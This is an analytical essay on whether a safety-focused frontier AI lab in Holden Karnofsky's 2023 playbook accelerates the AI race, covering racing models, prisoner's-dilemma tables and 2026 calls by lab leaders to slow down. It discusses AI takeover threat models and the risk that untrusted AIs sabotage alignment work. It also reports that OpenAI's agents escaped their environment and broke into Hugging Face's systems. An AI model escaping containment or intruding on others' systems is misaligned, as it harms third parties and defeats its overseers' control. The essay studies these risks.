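# Does the careful frontier lab in Karnofsky's playbook worsen the AI race?

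## What Karnofsky's playbook asks of a careful AI lab

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some of the people most worried about where those models are heading have joined or founded frontier labs, reasoning that if somebody is going to build the technology, it should be somebody who takes the danger seriously. Holden Karnofsky made a version of this argument in June 2023, when he listed a "successful, careful AI lab" among four ways to lower the risk. The usual objection is that such a lab joins the race and makes everyone go faster.

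Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had recommended around $2 billion in grants by mid-2023. He took leave from the foundation in March 2023 to work on AI risk directly. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky (2023) does not claim any new ideas and draws on conversations with the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman.

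He also has a large personal stake in the question. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is co-founder and president of Anthropic, the frontier lab that makes the Claude models. He disclosed this in the playbook, along with her "significant equity" in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and warned that it might affect his views. His stake has grown since. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. He works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which links levels of AI capability to the protections they require, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He led the development of the policy's third version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts Amodei's holding at about 241 million shares, worth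 $14.2 billion at the last private price before the company's stock market listing. That count includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to Karnofsky. Amodei chairs the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, though a trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. These ties are a good reason not to take Karnofsky's word for which labs deserve trust, though they have no bearing on whether his arguments hold.

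### The worry, and why he offers no plan

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers don't have much insight into whether the models they train have goals, or which ones, and Karnofsky fears that sloppy training could produce a very capable system whose aims set it against people. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), the 80,000 Hours podcast episode of 31 July 2023, he argued that AIs no more capable than the most capable humans would be dangerous enough, because people can copy software and the copies could come to outnumber humanity.

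Karnofsky worries most about speed. Once AIs can do the work of AI researchers, they can make AI more efficient. Doubling the efficiency lets twice as many AIs run on the same hardware, and all of them can look for the next improvement. He thought this loop could take the world from nearly human-level systems to far more powerful ones in months or years. If the same progress took several decades, he said, he "wouldn't really be that worried". So on his own account, a lab does real harm if it brings forward transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and the good the lab does has to make up for that harm.

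Karnofsky prefers a "playbook" to a "plan" for avoiding an AI catastrophe. He thinks a plan suits cases like starting a company, where doing nothing means almost certain failure and success takes several separate achievements. He thinks humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety grows no further and discovers nothing surprising, though he says that chance is obviously not good enough. His playbook is therefore a set of moves, each of which helps a little if it goes fairly well and a lot if it goes very well, even when people neglect the others.

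Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain by default sees little value in small improvements, and will probably judge a careful lab mainly by whether it shortens the time before powerful AI arrives. Karnofsky told the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, that he was "way less than 50/50" on the view that doom is 98% or 99% likely.

For Karnofsky to count the outcome as a success, somebody has to build the first safe, roughly human-level AI, which might be trivial or "fiendishly hard". Somebody then has to keep other developers from deploying dangerous systems. He hopes that cautious developers, with help from safe AIs, will come to outnumber incautious ones and slow or stop them, so that a small early lead grows.

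Karnofsky proposes four interventions. Alignment research looks for ways to make AIs pursue what their developers intend, and for convincing demonstrations of cases where they don't. Standards and monitoring would combine tests for dangerous capabilities with a rule against training or deploying systems that fail them. The rule would be voluntary at first and might later become law. Information security aims to stop thieves, especially states, from taking a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The remaining intervention is the careful lab. Karnofsky called it "highly controversial" and noted that his readers often assumed it did more harm than good.

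### What the lab is for

Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine a lab that is "even moderately competitive on capabilities" and substantially more concerned about alignment than its peers. The lab need not lead or meet any fixed standard of care, so it can qualify with less care if the other labs are reckless. On the podcast, he instead described a frontier company that was building some of the world's biggest models and bringing in a lot of money. Such a company can do more good than a moderately competitive one, but it is also much harder to argue that its presence doesn't affect the pace of AI development.

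Money is the most straightforward benefit. A profitable lab could pay for a lot of alignment research and other work, such as on standards. Karnofsky compared this to earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate the salary. But a donor can fund alignment research without building anything, and his better argument is about access. He said you learn little about dangerous abilities by testing a toy model instead of the most capable one. Outsiders do get some access. ARC Evals, a testing group that he advised, examined whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could make copies of itself in the wild. The group concluded that it could not, as far as the group could tell, but had not yet tried training the model further for the task. Karnofsky had nevertheless come to think that outside auditing is quite hard, because a lab knows its own models better and has many versions and features that it can't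 easily share all at once.

He also expects the lab to develop practices, especially in governance and security, that other companies then copy. He reasons that a company will far more readily adopt something that already works elsewhere, such as a way of protecting model weights, than experiment with its own method. The lab could also help safety standards spread, since some company has to adopt them first. Karnofsky thought that once several top labs had committed to a standard, the holdouts would begin to look odd and have more trouble attracting talent and customers. He had seen this happen in campaigns for farm animal welfare.

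Working at the lab would also give people who care about alignment credibility and experience with AI systems and AI companies, which they could later use at other labs or in government. On the podcast, Karnofsky suggested that the company itself could influence how people think about regulating AI and act as a "legitimiser".

The last item on his list is the harm of speeding up AI development and adding to the hype, which he thinks the lab can mostly avoid if it releases nothing more advanced than what other labs have already released. He thinks it could still make big profits this way. The rest of the modest case depends on the lab avoiding this harm, because money and experienced staff do little to make up for having less time to use them.

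If the lab succeeded on a much larger scale, it would be several months ahead of everyone else when the first roughly human-level systems arrived. It could then set enormous numbers of them to work on alignment. Karnofsky estimated on the podcast that a few months of this might equal thousands of years of human research. If that research didn't find a way to make AI safe, the same systems could do threat assessment, finding out how dangerous AI systems are and producing demonstrations strong enough to persuade others. Karnofsky thinks it matters who gets there first because a different owner might use those months to develop faster algorithms, or a product that makes money and does nothing about the risk.

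Wiblin pointed out that the lab would be asking AIs it does not trust to make themselves trustworthy. Karnofsky agreed that there was "a lot to hate about this idea" but said it could work as long as the AIs were not yet able or inclined to sabotage the effort.

The lab may not have much of a lead to use, either. In a comment on safety standards that Karnofsky quotes in the playbook, Shulman supposes that the effective computing power behind AI grows fourfold or more each year. A developer with one sixteenth of the leader's resources could then produce an equally dangerous system within one to two years, and sooner if growth had sped up. Most frontier rivals have far more than a sixteenth. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic is on course for a lead of less than a month. Having a lead is also in tension with the promise not to speed up the race. A lab can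 in principle do both by keeping its best model to itself, but it must then advance the frontier in private to have any lead to use.

### Karnofsky's own doubts

Karnofsky introduces his reservations with "This is a tough one." AI labs can do almost unlimited harm, and he finds it hard to get a reliable signal from any lab's leaders that theirs won't. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, a lab's leaders can always argue that they must move fast and raise money now to stay relevant and do good later. They might be right, but a lab that intends to become careful can then behave for years like one that never will. Both will be racing, that is, developing or releasing AI faster, or with less care, because competitors might get ahead.

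Karnofsky says that anyone who helps a lab stay in the race had better have judged well how far to trust its leadership, and he sees no failsafe way to do that. Still, he thought the conventional wisdom in 2023 about which major labs were the better actors contained some information and was not wildly off. He calls helping AI labs "the trickiest and highest-downside intervention on my list", but thinks it is quite plausibly a good thing to do in many cases.

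Karnofsky was, if anything, more guarded in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said a lab bent on profit and winning takes the place of someone who could have put the same money and expertise to good use, and gives everyone less time to work out what is going on. He expressly declined to advise people to "go start an AI lab immediately" and called his view "not a ringing endorsement". He defended only the narrower claims that some labs may balance safety against success well enough to deserve help, that someone who researches them carefully can sometimes tell which, and that it would be a mistake to assume all such work is bad by default. He would not name a lab to join, and told listeners not to trust him if he did, because of his conflict of interest.

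Wiblin pressed Karnofsky with a version of the racing objection that assumes no bad faith. Safety-minded people were then backing DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each group hoping its own choice would lead. The labs cannot all lead, so the combined effort might speed up the whole field and give the safest lab no advantage. Karnofsky replied that all three might be better than the alternatives. He also thought that people's choices could lean the right way even when they disagreed, with perhaps 60% backing one lab, 30% another and 10% the third. This is a fair answer about who gets ahead, but it does less to address the worry about pace. The favoured lab's edge in support over the runner-up is only 30 percentage points, while everyone who works on making models more capable, at any lab, speeds up the field.

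### Taking the objection apart

"It makes everyone go faster" combines several claims that can be true or false independently, and people who reject the careful lab don't all rely on the same one.

The strength of the objection depends on the lab's marginal speed-up, which is how much earlier transformative AI arrives because the lab exists. The objection looks weak if the speed-up is a few days, but a lab that speeds things up by a year has a great deal to make up for.

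Rivals might slow down if the careful lab did, provided that racing is a coordination problem, in which all parties would prefer to slow down together but none will do so alone. Karnofsky doubts this, because he thinks most of the people pushing AI forward don't share the careful lab's worry. In that case a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops while its competitors continue, removes that developer's own contribution to the pace and changes little else.

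Safety measures take money, staff time and speed, a burden known as the safety tax, and a lab under competitive pressure can abandon them. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, discussed how the company can maintain its safety measures and still keep up. The hopeful possibility is a race to the top, in which labs copy or outdo each other's safety practices. If the lab's care neither lasts nor spreads, it does little to offset even a very small marginal speed-up.

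## How much does one more leading lab speed up AI?

A company with the best AI product can take its time over the next one. Once a second company comes close, the leader has a reason to release sooner, and every impressive release draws more money and people into the field. Transformative AI then arrives earlier, leaving the world less time to prepare. But Karnofsky wrote in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that he had never seen a convincing case that working at an AI lab is bad regardless of its benefits, since a lab can fairly easily keep the speed-up it adds small.

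Karnofsky agreed with his critics that speeding up AI is bad, so they disagree mainly about how much one lab speeds it up. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, an early 2023 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he hoped that more people would come to understand the risks if AI took longer to develop. Alignment research, safety standards and security were all at an early stage, and he worried that too much money arriving too fast would fund many incautious companies. He thought transformative AI was at least 10% likely within ten years.

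### An argument about months

In the comments under the playbook on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter objected that a lab that stays at the frontier and releases products makes the front-runner "feel the heat". Karnofsky agreed that such a lab adds pressure but thought the effect was small "in a setting with lots of players", because the leader would be under plenty of pressure whatever any one of them did.

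The commenter answered that there were few players, since only OpenAI and Anthropic had top-level products and Google had not been a serious competitor for seven months. Without Anthropic, in the commenter's view, OpenAI could have kept offering ChatGPT for longer, and then GPT-4 without plugins or the ability to run code. Now it also had to respond to a version of Claude that could take in 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The commenter guessed that over nine months Anthropic's existence had caused two significant new features and brought transformative AI forward by 3 to 5 months, mostly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it otherwise would have.

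Part of this guess is hard to check because Claude was not yet public when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Any pressure on OpenAI to release ChatGPT came from what it knew or feared about a rival's unreleased model.

Karnofsky's main reply was that it is "a big leap" to assume that releasing a product some months early brings transformative AI forward by the same number of months. OpenAI already had the technology behind ChatGPT. If it had held the product back, research and the training of larger models would have continued, and the labs already at work had enough money to go at close to full speed. He also assumed that GPT-4 would have come out on the same date either way and been just as impressive and profitable.

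A delay to ChatGPT would then have mattered mainly through investment, and its effect depends on what investors respond to. If ChatGPT created so much excitement that money and talent needed only time to arrive, an earlier release gave them a head start. If investors instead respond to how capable the best visible systems are, GPT-4 would have brought them in at the same time anyway. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. The effect also depends on where the money goes. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up progress a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on research towards general AI.

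The first commenter thought that releasing a product three months early might bring transformative AI forward by more than three months, because AI helps to build better AI and early investment leads to more investment. Karnofsky didn't see how. He argued that almost all the releases that excite investors would have happened at some point before transformative AI anyway, so having them three months earlier should bring it forward by three months at most. He seems to be right about a one-off early release. If progress follows the same curve but starts three months sooner, it reaches every later point three months sooner. An extra competitor would have a larger effect only if it made progress faster, for example by keeping its rivals under pressure year after year. The commenter suggested something like this, saying that each new feature pushes the other teams to find another, but the early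 release of ChatGPT is not evidence for it.

Karnofsky also pointed out that ChatGPT's earlier release got policymakers' attention sooner. For anyone who hopes regulation will slow AI down, this offsets some of the harm from speeding it up. He suspected that the time since the public first got excited matters more for regulation than for research. The commenter expected a careful lab to oppose any rule that really slowed the labs down, which would shrink this benefit.

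Karnofsky acknowledged that in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, he had been "quite a bit more negative" about the careful lab because he worried about this kind of acceleration. By 2023 the excitement had arrived, and one more lab seemed to add much less to it. He thought the downsides had continued to fall since he published the playbook, though he remained "ambivalent". His defence therefore works better for a lab that joins a race already under way than for one that helped to start it, and Anthropic was founded in 2021, before that excitement.

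This view is also in some tension with his early 2023 essay, which came out after ChatGPT and rejected the idea that it was "too late" to avoid hype and acceleration, because investment still had "tons of room to go up". The essay and this view can both be right if each lab's share of the effect shrinks while the total keeps growing. But if investment could still rise a long way, a very impressive release from any lab could still help raise it.

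### A worked example

The risk a careful lab adds by speeding up AI products depends on how much of that speedup carries over to transformative AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lab causes the field's products to come out four months earlier, and that each month of lost preparation adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If transformative AI also comes four months earlier, the lab adds 2 percentage points of risk. If only a quarter of the speedup carries over, transformative AI comes one month earlier and the lab adds 0.5 points.

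Now suppose the lab makes it 20 percentage points more likely that a careful developer is in the lead when it matters, and that having a careful leader lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. The benefit is 20% of 5, or 1 point. The lab breaks even if half of the speed-up carries over, does harm on balance if all of it does, and does good if only a quarter does.

The benefit is no more certain than the harm. A later LessWrong post, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, concedes that Anthropic may not bring transformative AI any closer, since several others are already racing. But it expresses doubt that Anthropic can get much of a lead while the rest of the world heads the same way, and that racing to automate AI research makes sense without one. If the lab made a careful leader only 5 percentage points more likely, rather than 20, the benefit would fall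 to 0.25 points, and even the smaller speed-up would do more harm than that.

The half-point price of a month is not fixed either. In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that a slowdown was "much less valuable before", even month for month. Ten years earlier, he thought, a delay would have postponed the risk without people doing very much with the extra time. By 2025 he wanted AI to slow down, and he could list 39 useful safety projects that he was excited to see people do. If a month is now worth a full point of risk, the costs in the example double:

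| Share of the four months that carries over | Added risk at 0.5 points a month | Added risk at 1 point a month |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 points | 4 points |
| Half | 1 point | 2 points |
| A quarter | 0.5 points | 1 point |

If the benefit is 1 point, the quarter carry-over now only breaks even. Karnofsky has argued that one lab now speeds up AI less than it used to, but also that time has become more valuable. A smaller speed-up therefore doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because the lost time matters more.

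### When supporters back different labs

The example has one careful lab in it, but Wiblin's objection in the podcast by Wiblin and Harris was about safety-minded people backing three.

Whether Karnofsky's 60/30/10 reply works depends on what those people would otherwise have done. If all of them would have built AI anyway, their choice of employer gives the favoured lab an advantage without adding to the overall pace, and his reply is a good one. But if none of them would have worked on AI capabilities without a lab they trusted, every one of them adds to the pace.

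At least some people seem to be in the second position. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* says that dozens of people who work on capabilities at Anthropic would not do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin is a critic of Anthropic and offers no survey, but Karnofsky said something similar in 2025, when he agreed that AI would slow down slightly if everyone who shared his concerns left the field.

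The reply also assumes that the 60% choose well. If most of them pick the wrong lab, the field speeds up just as much and a less careful company gets the advantage. Wiblin thought people choosing where to work probably relied mostly on word of mouth, and suggested that somebody keep a public scorecard of the labs' safety practices. A scorecard could improve people's choices, but it wouldn't reduce the number of people speeding up the field.

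### A model of teams that cut corners

Competition can also make labs less careful, whether or not it speeds up AI. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

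A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because the risk of disaster is now ε higher in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

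With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 75% for four. An eleventh team raises it only from 90% to about 91%. So the model supports Karnofsky's view that one more competitor matters less in a crowded field, but only because the teams have very little safety left to give up by then.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can be higher when every team can see every other team's capability. In the same example, it rises from 50% to 67% for two teams, and adding teams always increases it further. Frontier labs publish test results and outsiders rank their models, so this version of the model is probably closer to the present race than the one in which teams have no information.

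Adding a team can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting for winning. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.6% for three.

The model gives good reason to worry about one more ordinary competitor. It is less informative about a careful one, because it treats every team as equally afraid of disaster and equally hostile to its rivals, and Karnofsky's lab is supposed to differ from its peers in exactly this way. The model also has no dates, so it can't be used to settle the argument about months.

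### Releasing nothing ahead of the others

Karnofsky expected a small speed-up mainly because a careful lab can hold back anything more advanced than what its rivals have released. Anthropic did roughly this at first, holding back a version of Claude it had in 2022 until March 2023, after ChatGPT's release. An anonymous forum post, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, warned that a release would speed up an arms race between Google and Microsoft, though its author later deleted most of the text. And if the LessWrong commenter is right that ChatGPT came out sooner because Anthropic existed, holding a model back does not remove the pressure on rivals, because they also react to what they expect a lab to do.

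Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and said the largest version beat its competitors on most common tests. Some people in the AI safety community felt misled because they had understood that the company would not push the frontier forward. Others replied that it had never publicly promised this. A commenter replying to Samin repeated hearsay that Anthropic held back newer models until OpenAI had moved ahead. The dispute about promises is relevant to whether to trust Anthropic, but for the pace of AI it matters only whether the company released something better than what was already available, and by its own account it had.

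In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Limiting access this way satisfies the wording of Karnofsky's condition if "releasing" means selling to everyone, but competitors still learned what was possible. In his early 2023 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that the fewer "flashy demos" a lab puts out, the better, and that the hype from seeing what a system can do might be more dangerous than the direct harm the system causes. In June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release with added safeguards.

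By November 2026 Anthropic was no longer meeting the condition. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest setting. Anthropic's defenders can no longer say that it speeds up AI only a little because it never releases ahead of the others. They have to rely on Karnofsky's other argument, that one company among many makes little difference.

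That argument has become stronger since 2023, when the commenter counted two companies at the top. In 2025, Wiblin spoke of "maybe five". But when a company's product ranks first, the others have to beat it, so that company's effect on the pace may well be larger than a one-fifth share.

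## Would rivals slow down if the careful lab did?

Some critics would object to the careful lab even if it brought transformative AI forward by only a few days. Each new lab can say that AI would arrive at about the same time without it, just as each person who drops a wrapper in a park can say that one wrapper hardly matters. If everyone reasons this way, the park fills with litter. On this view, the world would be better off if everyone who reasons like this stayed out of the race, so anyone who joins it is part of the problem.

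In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky agreed that a world where lots of people help AI labs seems worse than one where hardly anyone does. But he thought the better world was "off the table", because most of the people pushing AI forward don't believe in the risk of catastrophe or don't care about it, and will carry on whatever the worried people decide. He concluded that someone who can't slow AI much by staying out, and who expects to do some good by joining, has a plausible argument that should be judged on its merits.

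He returned to the subject in the 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He accepted the moral principle and gave littering as an example of where it applies, but said that AI is different. He suspected that some of the people developing it would happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business of all time.

The objection depends on a link between one lab's choice and its rivals' choices. The link could be causal, if rivals feel less pressure once the careful lab slows down. Philosophers also discuss a link that involves no influence. Suppose identical twins sit in separate rooms and face the same decision. Neither can affect the other, but they think so much alike that each can expect the other to choose the same way. Each twin then has a reason to consider what happens if both make the same choice, as well as what happens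 if only one does.

Karnofsky calls this non-causal decision theory, and he thinks it doesn't help the critics because it works only for people who reason alike. An executive who isn't worried about AI doesn't weigh the considerations that might keep a worried person out, so a worried person who stays out has no reason to expect the executive to do the same.

### Two kinds of race

The critics have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table below shows how each lab ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the careful lab's ranking first.

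| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful lab slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Careful lab races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other slows, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed together. An enforceable agreement to slow down would help them both.

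Now suppose the rival thinks the danger is exaggerated and expects to win. It would rather see both labs race than both slow down.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful lab slows** | 3, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Careful lab races** | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both labs still race, but no agreement would now benefit both. If they slowed down together, the careful lab's payoff would rise from 2 to 3 and the rival's would fall from 3 to 2. Someone would have to change the rival's mind about the risks or force it to slow down. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he saw no way to get the risk really low unless governments played an important part and everyone had to follow the same rules. He compared the careful lab to someone surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, who isn't betraying anyone in a prisoner's dilemma by fighting back.

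One assumption in the tables favours Karnofsky. The careful lab scores 2 for racing against a racing rival and only 1 for slowing down alone. For a lab that cares about the world's safety, this ordering is right only if its presence in the race does more good than harm, which the critics dispute. If the lab mostly adds speed, the two scores should be swapped, and the lab should stay out even if every rival is determined to race. Karnofsky's answer therefore shows that taking part is not enough to condemn the careful lab, but it leaves open whether the lab's benefits outweigh the time lost because it speeds up the race.

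### If everyone who is worried left

Wiblin asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would slow down at all if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky thought progress would slow mainly because Anthropic's staff would stop working on capabilities. He expected the rivals to think "This is awesome!" because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to work at the frontier.

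Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes nearly the opposite view of how rivals respond. He argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race. If he is right, Anthropic's departure should relieve some of the pressure. The remaining labs could be both pleased to lose a competitor and a little less hurried.

Karnofsky then considered a much larger departure, in which everyone in the world who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and wants it to move a lot slower stayed away from AI companies. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down", because the remaining companies would take all the investment and a lot of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown itself but thought the departure would do more harm than good.

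This is the fairest test of the "part of the problem" argument, because it assumes that everybody who thinks like Karnofsky leaves the AI companies. Both the harm and the benefit of their staying are then larger than one lab's share. The harm is all the time the world loses because worried people work at AI companies, and the benefit is everything they achieve there. Karnofsky quantified neither, and "slight" could mean a few weeks or several months. If their leaving gave the world three more months, and each month reduced the risk by a full percentage point, as in the version of the worked example where lost time matters more, worried people would have to reduce the risk by more than 3 points from inside the companies to justify being there.

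The answer also depends on how many people share the worry and how senior they are. If the heads of most leading labs shared it and left, AI development would slow a great deal.

### What the leaders want

Wiblin suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might have been real earlier, when a few worried labs were in the lead, and that leaders might be hiding their fears. Karnofsky conceded that if every leading lab was going ahead only because the others were, the problem should be solvable.

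Wiblin's point about the early years means that labs that could have agreed to go slowly, but instead built products that drew less worried companies into the race, can't use those companies as an excuse. But at least one worried leader, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (Daniela Amodei's brother), says he saw little point in slowing down then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

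A company's lobbying is better evidence of whether its leader wants to slow down than its speed is. A leader who wants to slow down but doesn't trust rivals to do the same will race, and so will a leader who simply wants to win. But the first should support a rule that makes every company slow down, while the second should oppose it.

Karnofsky returned to the question in February 2026 in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the new version of Anthropic's policy. The new version drops the implied promise to pause alone. In the post's Q&A, he asks how sure he is that a voluntary industry-wide pause can't happen, and whether Anthropic is signalling that it will be the first to defect. He replies that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause or slowdown looked like a real alternative, but he doesn't want it to commit in advance to pausing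 regardless of what others do.

He still "strongly" thinks that a prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. He thinks some companies not very far behind the frontier, which he declines to name, would treat any unilateral pause as an opportunity, though he allows that this could change. His current claim is easier to defend than the one he made in 2025, because it requires only a few determined companies within reach of the leaders. It also leaves more room for cooperation, because if the leaders all wanted to slow down, they could do so together for as long as their lead lasted.

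A lab that paused might also alarm the public and get governments to act, whatever its rivals wanted. Karnofsky thinks this would probably backfire at present because of a "grey zone", in which a lab can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet persuade others that they are dangerous. He fears people would see a pause now as crying wolf, but he thinks a unilateral pause to sound the alarm could be the best option one day.

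### The calls to slow down in 2026

Five months later, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI that automates AI research. The statement says that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace deliberately. The signatories describe a coordination problem, and they know the labs from inside, though most of them don't decide what their employers do.

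In September the leaders began to say similar things. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

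In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Altman agreed that labs should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details needed refining but the direction was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

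The heads of four leading labs endorsed slower progress little more than a year after Karnofsky said most players were going to race. If they meant it, competition among the top labs now looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma than he thought. His "slight slowing down" also looks out of date, since people who share at least some of his worry now run much of the industry.

Their agreement committed them to very little, though. Admitting evaluators doesn't slow a lab down by itself, and a promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing until they do. Axios also quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who said tech companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome rules like these, at least if they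 bind its rivals too.

No joint slowdown followed that autumn. In an interview with Oreskovic (2026), *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, Altman had suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon. By October he was taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

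This doesn't prove that the leaders were insincere. Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back, which is why Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver. The government also opposed slowing down. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that President Trump called the idea behind Amodei's proposal a "sick conspiracy".

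Even if all the American labs agreed to slow down, competition from China would limit how long they could delay progress. Amodei estimates they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If they stopped completely, Chinese labs would catch up within that time. At half speed, catching up would take twice as long, but the American labs would still have delayed their own progress by only 6 to 12 months. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. The American labs could delay for longer if Chinese labs depend on copying their models, because a slowdown would then hold back the Chinese labs too.

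Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, with negotiations to follow. The group hopes a rival will respond to restraint, whereas Karnofsky expects rivals to take advantage of it.

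### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

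On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on labs to agree on limits to how smart AI gets, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They proposed that all labs hold back together, which is different from matching Anthropic's delay. Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have replied publicly in the following days.

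Amodei considers Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run very substantial in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. This fits Karnofsky's argument that bringing a product forward by some months needn't bring transformative AI forward by nearly as much, although delaying one training run is a much smaller change than removing a whole lab.

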